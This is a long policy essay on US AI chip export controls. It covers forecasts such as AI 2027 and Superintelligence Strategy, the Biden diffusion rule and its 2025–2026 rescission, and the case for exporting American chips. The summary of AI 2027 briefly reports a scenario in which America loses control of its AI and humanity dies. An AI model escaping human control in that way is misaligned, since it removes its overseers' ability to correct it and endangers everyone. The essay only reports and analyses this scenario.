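*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors, presents its forecast of the next few years as a story. Kokotajlo is another former OpenAI researcher, and Lifland is a competitive forecaster. Co-author Scott Alexander summarises the plot in *Introducing AI 2027*: coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially, AI passes human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028.

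In the story, export controls have partly worked. China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute in 2026, made up of smuggled chips, weaker chips bought legally and chips from Huawei. Beijing then gathers much of its compute at one enormous site. It also steals the weights of the leading American model, which keeps it close to parity.

A supporter of controls could cite the 12 percent as a success, though it is an assumption in a scenario, not a measurement. The small share should also keep hurting China after the theft, because a country with fewer chips can run fewer copies of the stolen AI researcher. Yet in the scenario America still doesn't feel safe, and the fear of a close rival pushes both countries to hurry.

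*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, America keeps racing, loses control of its AI, and humanity dies. In the other, the leading company slows down and builds systems that people can understand and control. The authors wrote the race ending first, then added the second to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same start. They say on the scenario's website that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they were aiming for accuracy.

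In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander argues that a narrow lead is dangerous. If both countries know that America will reach superintelligence three months before China, China has to either accept defeat or do something drastic, such as bombing American data centres. At best, he thinks, that moment creates an opportunity for a deal.

The group's policy proposals fit this reading better than they fit a simple call to deny China chips. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* proposes a registry of chips, a package for converting data centres so that they can run models but not train them, and preparation for coordinating with adversaries. A registry would help catch smugglers, but it would also help two governments check that each was keeping a promise to slow down.

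### Chips as enriched uranium

The comparison with nuclear material comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that governments treat advanced chips "like we treat enriched uranium". Both are hard to make, and the amount a country has largely determines what it can build. Chips are also physical objects, so officials can count and track them in a way they can't with algorithms.

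Their system would begin with a licence that names the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Buyers with a good record could earn exemptions if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres, helped by cameras that reveal tampering. A chip can estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from known landmarks, and it could shut down if it was in the wrong country. It could also be designed to need regular electronic permission to keep working, or to connect only to chips on an approved list.

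These measures are aimed mainly at terrorists and small pariah states. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that China will guard its own chips in the same way, and they recall that the United States helped Russia secure its uranium after the Soviet Union collapsed. Their nuclear analogy therefore differs from the one Amodei used at Davos, which compared China to North Korea. They treat China more like Russia, a rival that already has the material and shares an interest in keeping it from others.

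The analogy weakens over time because the number of chips needed for a given model falls, while the uranium needed for a bomb stays about the same. If methods improve fourfold a year, as Amodei guesses, a dangerous model that takes 10,000 chips today would take about ten in five years. Tracking every chip could delay a terrorist group's access to such a model, but the delay gets shorter as methods improve.

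### A lead or a stalemate

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence between the great powers called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals will sabotage the project, because they are in danger whether that state controls its superintelligence or loses control of it. They might start by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then openly attack the cooling or power supply, and as a last resort strike the data centre. Burying the data centre would offer some protection, but construction could take three to five times as long. Knowing this, no state would attempt a monopoly, and superintelligence would come later.

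Aschenbrenner sees much of the same danger, writing in a footnote that countries will have a big incentive to disable each other's clusters before someone pulls irreversibly ahead. He wants America to build a lead of about two years and use it partly for safety work and partly to offer China a deal, in which China would accept rules against proliferation in return for non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits. He thinks a treaty between equals would be unstable, because either side could break out in secret and win within months.

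The two positions can't easily be combined. A two-year lead makes Aschenbrenner's deal possible, but Hendrycks and his co-authors see such a lead as a reason for China to attack, since superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". If they are right, chip controls that produced a large lead would make sabotage more likely. The same objection applies to Anthropic's hope for a lead of 12 to 24 months.

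They also disagree about secrecy. Aschenbrenner thinks that with government help, labs can keep their algorithms from China. Hendrycks and his co-authors consider security against a superpower implausible. They write that a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and that removing them would drive that talent abroad. They would settle for keeping weights away from terrorists.

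A difficulty with MAIM is knowing when to act. It is meant to deter states from handing AI research over entirely to AI, which Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish from today's AI-assisted research. If this made research ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year. But a company can automate its research gradually, in the same buildings where it serves ordinary customers, so a rival watching from outside gets no clear signal that the research has become fully automated. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest inspections, possibly by AI systems that report only whether a site is complying. Inspections would help, but a country would have to agree to them, which brings back some of the problems with treaties that deterrence was meant to avoid.

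### Who took up the essays

A citation of one of these essays shows that the writer knew it. A statement that the essay changed someone's mind would be stronger evidence of influence. Similar ideas alone are weak evidence, because people in Washington and San Francisco were hearing the same forecasts from many sources.

The most prominent candidate is the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In November 2024, five months after *Situational Awareness*, its *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give their supplies its "DX" rating, which puts an order ahead of others. The recommendation gives no date for AGI, and it defines AGI by two different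 thresholds, being at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains and surpassing the sharpest minds at every task.

Jacob Helberg, a member of the US-China commission, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). The commission's report of nearly 800 pages mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in its recommendations, and offers no evidence for that claim. Another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, said in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that he had proposed the idea to his colleagues, arguing that America should expect China to surprise it and should move first. He named no essay, so his account shows only a resemblance to the insider essays, and a partial one, because the AGI recommendation concerns funding and does not mention chip sales. The link to controls came later, when the commission's vice chair, Randall Schriver, told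 Axios that the news about DeepSeek was helpfully timed for an administration considering tighter controls.

Hendrycks and his co-authors cite the commission's proposal but reject it. They argue that satellites could see an AI Manhattan Project in the desert and that China would not wait passively for the United States to finish it.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) links to both *Situational Awareness* and the commission's report, and it shares Aschenbrenner's concern about espionage. It adds that American data centres depend on Chinese-made components, which could be used for surveillance. It also links to a post by Ivanka Trump, who had shared Aschenbrenner's essay. A commenter on a forum thread, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, suggested that her post may have mattered more than the commission's proposal. That is the commenter's impression, and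 sharing an essay doesn't show that it changed any policy.

In a May 2025 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, Vice President JD Vance said he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. Fear of China leads to catastrophe in the scenario, yet Vance still gave it as a reason for doubting a pause. The interview doesn't show that *AI 2027* persuaded him, and the administration rescinded the diffusion rule in the same month.

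Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden's White House on AI, told the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that extraordinarily capable AI would quite likely arrive during Trump's presidency. His forecast resembles those in the essays, but he had been writing about computing power and national security since 2020, well before any of them appeared. Anthropic's pair of scenarios for 2028 also resembles *AI 2027* in form, but the outcome depends on whether Washington tightens the controls, while in *AI 2027* it depends on whether the leading American company slows down.

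### The calendar and the revised dates

The main controls date from October 2022 and October 2023, too early for any of these documents to have caused them. *Situational Awareness* could have influenced decisions from the second half of 2024 onwards. In December 2024, for example, BIS restricted the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and Aschenbrenner had wondered in a footnote why China could still import it. This is weak evidence of influence, since anyone who studied Chinese chipmaking could have noticed the same gap.

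The diffusion rule came out in January 2025, before *Superintelligence Strategy* and *AI 2027*, so of the three only Aschenbrenner's essay could have contributed to it. After the other two appeared, several of the most important decisions loosened the controls, including ending the diffusion rule and allowing H200 sales. Dubach counts looser export controls among the developments that contradicted Aschenbrenner's expectations. The essays may have given supporters of controls a vocabulary and a sense of urgency, but the record doesn't show that they drove the policy.

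Their dates have also moved. When *AI 2027* appeared, Kokotajlo's median forecast was already 2028. In November 2025 he said that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario, and gave a date of around 2030 with a lot of uncertainty. That estimate predates the acceleration that Amodei reported from the summer of 2026, so it may be out of date. A move from 2027 to 2030 matters for chip policy mainly because it gives China three more years to make its own chips.

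## The AI diffusion rule and its rescission in May 2025

In January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, BIS issued the diffusion rule, which limited where companies could install advanced AI chips up to the end of 2027. Neither the Biden officials who announced the rule nor the Trump officials who announced its end in May 2025 gave a date for human-level AI. The rule does look like a policy designed for short timelines, because Aschenbrenner and Amodei expected AI to match or surpass humans within the period it covered. Despite the May announcement's title, BIS only stopped enforcing the rule then and left it in the regulations until November 2026.

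### Three groups of countries

Before the diffusion rule, exporters needed a licence to send the most powerful chips to China and to certain other countries that US regulations list because of arms embargoes, missile technology or similar concerns. The new rule required a licence for every destination, with exceptions. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) is an archived copy of the text.

Companies in 18 allied countries could keep buying chips almost freely. The allies were Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and 11 other European countries. BIS kept its presumption of denial for about two dozen embargoed places, including China, Russia and Iran. It considered a company's headquarters as well as its address, so it treated the German office of a Chinese firm as Chinese.

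All other countries fell into a middle group, which included Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, India, Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The law firm Gibson Dunn's guide *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) says that, in the US government's view, none of these countries had yet adopted the kind of controls on chips and computing power that the United States and its closest allies had. The same cap applied to all of them, though some were treaty allies and others were suspected smuggling routes.

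### The caps, in chips

BIS set the caps in units of total processing performance, its measure since October 2023. An H100 does 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it counts for 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 units. Each country in the middle group could receive 790 million units:

790,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

Each country's cap was a combined total for 2025, 2026 and 2027. BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its cap and refuse them afterwards. A government that matched American policies on export controls and technology security could have its cap doubled.

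The other limits convert in the same way.

| Limit | Million units | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence, per buyer per year | 26.9 | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025-2027 | 790 | 49,900 |
| Country cap with a government agreement | 1,580 | 99,800 |
| Authorised national company, early 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| Authorised national company, early 2026 | 1,899 | 119,900 |
| Authorised national company, 2027 | 5,064 | 319,900 |

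The caps were set in units of performance, so more powerful chips used them up faster. A Blackwell chip counted for about 36,000 units, so a country that bought only Blackwells would have reached its cap at around 22,000 chips.

A cap of 50,000 H100s is half the size of the cluster xAI built in Memphis. If all 50,000 chips worked on one model at 40 percent of their rated 16-bit speed, they would take about two months to perform 10^26 operations, the amount of training at which BIS began to control a model's weights. A country could therefore have trained a model at that threshold under the cap, although it would more likely have divided its chips among many buyers. The cap did rule out the much larger clusters that American companies were planning for the following years.

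### Companies that could exceed the caps

Company authorisations would have exempted most large data centres from the country caps. A company from the United States or one of the 18 allies could apply for "universal" status, a single approval to build in most of the world. It then had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the United States and the allied countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with a million H100s could have put up to 250,000 in the middle group of countries, but no more than 70,000 of them in India. The law firm Gibson Dunn found no precedent in the export regulations for regulating where a company keeps its own equipment.

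Companies from the middle group could apply for "national" status, one country at a time, and their limits rose each quarter. Chips exported to either kind of authorised company did not count against the host country's cap.

Both kinds had to meet strict security conditions. Their data centres needed the level of protection the US government requires for its most sensitive unclassified cloud data, with no windows in the server areas and either constant patrols or alarms that brought guards within 15 minutes. Companies had to screen staff, report on their chips twice a year and prepare for attempts to seize them. They also had to show that they no longer depended on advanced Chinese chips or networking equipment. This requirement protected the data centres from espionage and also protected American suppliers' market share.

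### The control on model weights

The diffusion rule also contained the first American export control on AI models themselves. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Sending them abroad would require a licence, which BIS would normally refuse to companies from outside the United States and the 18 allies. American and allied companies could still store their own weights in countries in the middle group if the site was secure enough.

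The rule exempted open models and any closed model weaker than the best open one, even if the closed model had taken more than 10^26 operations to train. Each strong open model released anywhere, including China, would therefore have freed some closed models from control.

The control covered models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips made with American technology. Gibson Dunn called this scope "breathtaking" and doubted that BIS could enforce it, since foreign developers might not know about the control or might not submit to it. The rule also left customers free to use a model through its developer's online service. It could have stopped someone from shipping the weights to China, but it would not have restricted distillation.

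### Where a short timeline enters the reasoning

In the opening of the rule's preamble, which appears in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS warned that better models could help people without expertise build chemical or biological weapons, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. BIS treated the amount of computing used to train a model as a reasonable proxy for its capability. By that reasoning, a government could limit who made the most dangerous models by limiting who had the largest computing clusters.

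Location mattered because a host government can seize a data centre's chips, and lax security can let a spy copy the model weights. In BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), Jake Sullivan said the rule would ensure that "frontier AI training infrastructure" stayed in the United States and closely allied countries. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) referred to "keeping frontier training at home". It also called for the world's AI to run "on American rails", an aim that diffusion advocates share. The Biden administration was trying to sell American AI to most of the world while keeping the biggest training sites at home or in closely allied countries.

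According to Gibson Dunn, BIS set the limits for national companies about 12 months, or one generation of models, behind the cluster it thought necessary for the most advanced models. The limits were about 120,000 H100s for early 2026 and about 320,000 for early 2027. If each limit matched what the most advanced models needed a year earlier, BIS expected the largest clusters to grow 2.7 times between early 2025 and early 2026. That is a little below the threefold rate Aschenbrenner used to predict AGI by 2027. BIS was apparently planning for similar growth in hardware, but it didn't say what that growth would lead to.

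The value of a 12-month lag depends heavily on when AI able to do nearly all human intellectual work arrives. If it arrived in 2027, companies would train it and store its weights in data centres built in 2025 and 2026, and Washington would have little time to move those data centres if they were in the wrong place. A limit that expired at the end of 2027 could therefore determine who guarded the model. If such AI arrived in 2037 instead, the chips of 2025 would be long obsolete and BIS would have had many chances to set new limits. Power stations, government agreements and commercial relationships last longer than chips, so early decisions about location would still matter, but much less.

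The officials didn't make this argument themselves. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS at the time, said that AI had been "rapidly progressing" and would "only grow more powerful". The preamble was more cautious, noting that improvements "may continue" as developers made their models larger and more efficient. Neither statement includes a threshold, a date or a probability. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes the three years as a "roadmap" to make the policy predictable for industry, and says BIS set no later limits because security needs, geopolitics and the AI industry were all changing. Officials seem to have chosen 2027 because it was as far ahead as they were willing to plan, not because they expected AGI by then.

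Short timelines may still have influenced some of the officials behind the rule. Ben Buchanan's forecast of extraordinarily capable AI during Trump's presidency makes this plausible, but he gave it after the Biden administration had left office, and the official case for the rule didn't depend on it.

### The objections and the replies to them

Steptoe, another law firm, reports that several prominent American AI and technology companies publicly criticised the rule, while other AI companies supported it.

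Critics' main commercial objection was that the rule would help America's competitors. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* summarises their fear that buyers who couldn't get enough American chips would turn to other suppliers, who would use the income to catch up. Nvidia was already making the same argument about Huawei in China.

Supporters could answer that the caps would affect few buyers. The White House said that the overwhelming majority of orders were for fewer than 1,700 chips, which needed no licence and didn't count towards a country's cap. A country that wanted more could still have 50,000 H100s before BIS started refusing. But the caps would have affected buyers planning enormous data centres, the customers a rival supplier would most like to win. The objection is therefore stronger than the share of orders suggests,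 provided that a rival could have supplied chips on that scale before 2028. Anyone who expected AGI by then could accept losing some later sales, which would worry someone with a longer timeline more.

American partners and allies also protested, according to Morrison Foerster, and the list of countries makes it easy to see why. Germany could buy unlimited chips while Poland faced a cap, although both belong to NATO and the European Union. BIS could reply that it judged countries by their export controls rather than their friendship with America, and that it offered a doubled cap to governments that tightened those controls. That standard was coherent as a way to prevent smuggling, but it did little for an ally that had given no sign of smuggling chips and needed an agreement with Washington to get a cap of 100,000.

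A third complaint was that the rule was too complex. Gibson Dunn counted more than two pages of small print in the Federal Register on the conditions for national status alone, and a company needed a separate authorisation for each country. The Biden administration said the rule streamlined licensing. This was true for buyers in countries where every large shipment had already required a licence, such as some in the Middle East. They could now make small purchases without a licence and large ones under a standing authorisation. But buyers in Poland or Brazil had not needed a licence before, so the rule added paperwork for them.

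Anthropic supported controls of this kind but thought part of the rule too loose. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, it asked for a lower limit on orders that buyers in the middle group could place without review, because it was concerned that smugglers could use these small orders. The rule already required exporters to tell BIS in advance about any such shipment worth 3.2 million units, or about 200 H100s, and buyers to certify that they were within their annual limit. Still, notifying BIS is a weaker check than needing its permission, and a smuggler with several unconnected front companies could have claimed an allowance for each.

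Harithas (2025) called the framework possibly "the most ambitious exercise of technological statecraft in modern history". He noted that it went far beyond the original restrictions on China by regulating who could import chips, how many, where they could install them and how they had to guard them. The framework was this broad because it was meant to control where frontier training takes place. It also set how much of their computing power American companies had to keep at home, which a narrower rule against smuggling would not have needed to do.

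### The announcement of May 2025

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On May 13 the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, who now ran BIS, ordered staff not to enforce it, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025).

The department gave several reasons:

- The rule would have stifled American innovation.
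- It would have burdened companies with heavy new regulatory requirements.
- It would have damaged diplomatic relations with the countries in the middle group.

BIS had also called the diffusion rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, and promised "a much simpler rule" that would ensure American dominance in AI. Kessler called the new approach a "bold, inclusive strategy" of sharing American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries.

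These reasons address the complaints of chip sellers and foreign governments, but not the case for controlling where companies train frontier models. The department didn't argue that AGI was too far off for the location of data centres to matter, or that it was so close that America should sell quickly. Vice President Vance had read *AI 2027*, but the stated grounds for the rescission don't mention AI timelines.

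Morrison Foerster notes that the rescission was announced during Trump's visit to the United Arab Emirates, which coincided with plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus there, reportedly with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. The rule would have capped the Emirates at 50,000 H100s, or 100,000 with an agreement. Authorised companies could have brought in more, so the rule would not necessarily have blocked the campus. But under the 7 percent limit, an American company would have needed the equivalent of almost 2.9 million H100s worldwide to put 200,000 there. A national company could have had 320,000 by 2027 if it met the security conditions. The rule would probably have forced the partners to divide the project between several owners or build it more slowly.

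### The three guidance documents

With the announcement, BIS issued three documents aimed more narrowly at China. In them, BIS told companies how it would interpret existing regulations, but it created no new ones.

The policy statement on AI training concerned chips outside China that Chinese companies might use remotely. An exporter might need a licence if it knew that a data centre would use its chips to train a model for a Chinese company, and that the model would be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a company couldn't avoid the requirement by not asking. The policy statement was still much weaker than the diffusion rule, which would have barred authorised companies from training the most advanced models for any Chinese customer, whatever the purpose.

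The guidance on diversion listed 11 warning signs of smuggling, including a customer that had never bought advanced chips before the October 2022 controls and a buyer that shared an address with a company on an American restricted list. BIS recommended that sellers check who owned their customers and visit the data centres, and said it might treat a failure to investigate as an aggravating factor in an enforcement case.

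The guidance on Chinese chips named Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. American rules forbid anyone to buy, use, sell or store an item if they know someone broke export controls to make it. BIS said companies had probably used American technology without permission to design or manufacture advanced Chinese chips, so it would presume the ban applied. A company anywhere in the world that ran a data centre on these Ascend chips therefore risked penalties, though BIS exempted people who obtained a chip only to test it.

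The Huawei guidance also partly addresses the objection that caps would drive buyers to China. BIS removed the limits on how many American chips the middle group could buy and, on the same day, warned buyers about the legal risk of using Huawei's chips, the main Chinese alternative. Both steps fit the policy of exporting the American AI stack that the administration developed in the following months.

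### A rule in force but not enforced

Commerce's web announcement said that it had "announced" a rescission, but the accompanying PDF said that it had "initiated" one. "Initiated" was accurate, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. Commerce told GAO that it had only begun the process of removing the rule, which stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations in the meantime.

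On February 26, 2026, BIS sent the White House a final rule that would rescind parts of the framework and replace it with a simpler one, but it withdrew the draft on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, had meanwhile asked GAO whether the announcement was a rule. Federal agencies have to submit new rules to Congress, which can vote to overturn them. Commerce argued that it had only told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO disagreed in May 2026, reasoning that a blanket order freeing every company from the diffusion rule's requirements changed companies' rights and obligations. It concluded that Commerce should have submitted the non-enforcement policy to Congress. GAO found nothing final to review on the planned rescission, which had been announced a year earlier.

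The gap between the written law and BIS's practice also caused confusion about China. Since 2023, companies had needed a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned firms in other countries. The diffusion rule had moved this requirement to a different section of the regulations, so when BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed with it. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS said the requirement still applied. BIS did not say so until about a year after it had stopped enforcing the diffusion rule.

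On November 19, 2026, a new interim rule formally removed most of the diffusion framework, including the control on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule kept an exception that lets companies ship chips abroad for development and manufacturing, and it kept American authority worldwide over foreign-made advanced chips. It also restored the earlier licence requirements for countries on the embargo, missile and security lists, so an exporter to Poland, for example, no longer formally needs a licence.

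BIS had promised a simple replacement, but the new rule added controls on remote access to chips abroad, a gap that the diffusion rule had also tried to close. Gibson Dunn had predicted in January 2025 that the concerns behind Biden's framework would continue to motivate Trump's officials, and on remote access they did. In its announcement, BIS (2026) referred to "super intelligence" chips and servers, but only as a name for the hardware, and it did not say when it expected superintelligence.

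## The argument for selling American chips worldwide

On December 3, 2026, two weeks after BIS removed most of the diffusion rule, the Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang about chip smuggling and Nvidia's sales to a company in Singapore. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, also gave the senators three principles for American leadership in AI:

- The nation does best when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology.
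- America should always have the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country.
- Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are important to America's freedom to innovate.

Huang didn't argue for these principles in the statement. He had defended the first one in April, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Jensen Huang*, questioned him for more than half an hour about selling to China. David Sacks, who became the White House's AI and crypto czar in 2025, made much the same case for the government. Their argument has five premises:

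1. Countries are choosing their AI infrastructure now.
2. The choice is hard to reverse, because developers, software and operators adapt to it.
3. A buyer who can't get American chips will buy Chinese ones.
4. Sales abroad pay for the next generation of American chips.
5. The country whose technology the world uses gains lasting influence.

AGI does not appear in any of the premises, and the deadline Sacks set was for market share. MeriTalk quotes him as saying that if American technology was "say, 80 percent of global compute" in five years, America would have won. The Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation* reports that in Pittsburgh he described losing as Huawei having 80 percent.

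America was already ahead by that measure. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and Huang told Patel that the United States has 100 times as much computing power as anywhere else. The case for hurrying therefore depends on how fast Huawei could grow and how likely its first customers would be to stay with it.

### The Action Plan, the export programme and the Gulf

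The White House adopted the argument in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan proposes selling the full American AI stack to every country willing to join an American-led alliance, and warns that allies will otherwise turn to rivals. It also calls for stricter enforcement of the chip controls. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, a 2026 opinion piece, criticises the plan for trying to deny Beijing chips but hardly discusses the proposed exports.

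On the day the White House published the plan, Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an export programme. The department launched it 90 days later, on October 21. According to Steptoe, a full-stack package includes chips, models, cloud services, data pipelines and security software. The department says the programme should help ensure that the next generation of the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology, standards and values, which is close to Huang's first principle.

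Companies had from April to June 2026 to form groups and propose packages, and the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reports 78 applications. In November the department chose the first 33. By then it had renamed the programme "American SI Exports", short for "Super Intelligence", although the packages contain ordinary commercial products. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes the software company Salesforce's package, which includes its cloud system, data management and AI agents that run on its own and other companies' models.

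American diplomats will show foreign governments a "menu" of these packages. Packages that buyers choose get faster export-control reviews, help from US officials in talks with the foreign government, and priority in referrals for federal financing. From November 30, companies could also apply for support for a single deal without offering the full stack.

Sixteen months passed between the executive order and the first approved packages, more than a quarter of the five years Sacks had allowed. It is also unclear how many sales the programme will add. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using the programme to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Such deals are a serious problem for the argument, because a sale keeps Huawei out only if Huawei might otherwise have won the customer. Salesforce says its technology already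 supports government work in more than 30 countries.

The largest chip deals came before the menu existed. The five-gigawatt campus in the United Arab Emirates dates from Trump's visit in May 2025. That November, Commerce allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 Blackwell chips each. Nvidia rates the GB300 at about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second. Multiplying 15,000 by the bit length of 4 gives 60,000 units of processing performance per chip, so each company's allowance is about 2.1 billion units. The diffusion rule would have capped each country at 790 million, or 1.58 billion with a government agreement.

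The Gulf states fit the first premise well. They have money and energy, they are building now, and they have no advanced chip industry of their own to protect. It is unclear whether Huawei could have filled orders of this size.

### How lock-in works

A model runs on a chip as a long series of kernels, small programs that each carry out one step of the calculation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Programmers write kernels for Nvidia's chips in CUDA, which comes with libraries of ready-made ones. Most developers work in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls the right kernels for them, so they never write their own.

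Moving to another company's chip means replacing everything below the framework. Engineers have to write any kernels that are missing for the new chip and tune any that are slow. They then have to divide the model among the chips in a new way, because the memory and the links between chips differ, and check that the model still gives the same results. Data centre staff also need to learn how the new machines fail.

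Huang gives three reasons why developers start with CUDA. Many people have tested it, so when a program fails, the fault is probably in the developer's own code. Several hundred million Nvidia GPUs are in use, so a CUDA program will run in many places. And every major cloud company rents out Nvidia chips, so a start-up can choose its provider later. Each developer who joins adds software that makes CUDA more useful to the next one.

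He also gives a rough idea of how much tuning helps. Nvidia's engineers work inside the AI labs, and he says that when they finish optimising a lab's software, the model often runs 50 percent faster, or even two or three times as fast, even though these labs already employ some of the best programmers in the world. A buyer with fewer experts could lose more than half the speed of a new chip with equally good specifications.

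But most of the cost of switching is fixed. Suppose adapting a company's software to a different chip takes 100 engineers a year, at $500,000 each, for a total of $50 million. A lab that spends $10 billion a year on computing would recover that within a year if the new chips were 0.5 percent cheaper, while a government agency that spends $100 million a year would need them to be 50 percent cheaper. Small buyers should therefore be much more locked in than large ones.

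Patel raised a version of this with Huang, pointing out that five cloud companies provide about 60 percent of Nvidia's revenue and can write their own kernels. Huang answered that most of those chips serve the cloud companies' outside customers, including tens of thousands of AI start-ups that want the most widely available system. That is a good answer for the start-ups, but it is less convincing for the few labs that train the strongest models, the buyers that matter most in the dispute over China.

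### What happened when models moved

Several of those labs already use more than one kind of chip. Patel noted that Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude were trained on TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, and that Claude also runs on Nvidia's GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Huang called Anthropic "a unique instance, not a trend". He said that Google and Amazon had invested heavily in the company when Nvidia was not ready to, and that Anthropic used their chips in return. This explains why Anthropic had a reason to switch, but it doesn't show that switching would be much harder for a Chinese lab with an equally strong reason, such as an American ban.

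The Chinese evidence comes mainly from DeepSeek. In September 2025 the company released V3.2-Exp with first-day support for Huawei's chips and for CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek’s new AI model debuts with support for China-native chips and CANN* reports that the Chinese chipmakers Cambricon and Hygon supported the model too. When DeepSeek released V4, its next major model, Huawei announced within hours that its whole line of Ascend SuperNode systems could run it, according to the South China Morning Post. Support on chips other than Nvidia's had typically lagged by months, TrendForce says, but several Chinese chipmakers were ready for V4 on release day.

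Huang had told Patel that the day DeepSeek "comes out on Huawei first" would be "a horrible outcome for our nation". Patel replied that an open model can run on any chip. So far the evidence from V4 supports Patel's point, since a customer in Brazil, for example, can run it without a Huawei chip. SemiAnalysis found that V4 ran very well on CUDA from its first days, and NVIDIA advertises it at more than 150 tokens (fragments of words) a second per user on a Blackwell system.

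Still, Huang has grounds to worry about the trend. Nvidia used to be the only chipmaker that could run a new model well on its first day, and a buyer comparing suppliers now has one less reason to choose it. The newsletter aiproem, in *Part 2*, cautions that V4 doesn't prove that CANN has matched CUDA, or that Huawei can replace Nvidia for training the most advanced models. Huawei did gain a demanding model to improve its software around. Running a finished model on a new chip is also easier than training one on it, so these launches provide little evidence about whether Chinese labs could give up Nvidia altogether.

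Huang prefers a comparison with the x86 and ARM processor designs, which he says have kept their users for decades because replacing them takes so much time and effort. Patel's counterexamples were Tesla's cars and Apple's iPhones, which sold well in China but did not lock in their customers, and Chinese companies caught up. Huang is right that a computing system is harder to replace than a car, but an open model's weights are just numbers, and the evidence from the labs suggests that a capable team can move them to another system when it has to.

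### Selling to third countries and selling to China

Diffusion advocates use the argument to support selling chips to China and selling them to other countries, and Sacks has distinguished these two policies more carefully than Huang. In Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition*, Sacks says that there are good arguments for refusing China the leading chips, but that America would regret restricting sales to everyone else. Many supporters of controls would agree, and Anthropic uses the diffusion advocates' term when it writes of locking in American infrastructure abroad.

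Huang objects to leaving China out. He estimates that China has about 40 percent of the world's technology industry and half of its AI developers, and he asked Patel why America should "give up the world" to protect a few companies that make models. In December he was less direct. He referred to the world's infrastructure in his first principle without saying whether that included China's, and he described policy towards China as a matter of earnest debate.

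The third premise changes most between the two policies. When Washington refuses a buyer in a third country, the buyer can turn to Huawei only if Huawei has chips to spare. Huawei makes few, and Chinese companies want them. Huang disputes this, saying that Huawei shipped "millions" of chips in a record year and that if its chips are weaker, customers will use twice as many. But that would use up Huawei's supply twice as fast, leaving fewer for export.

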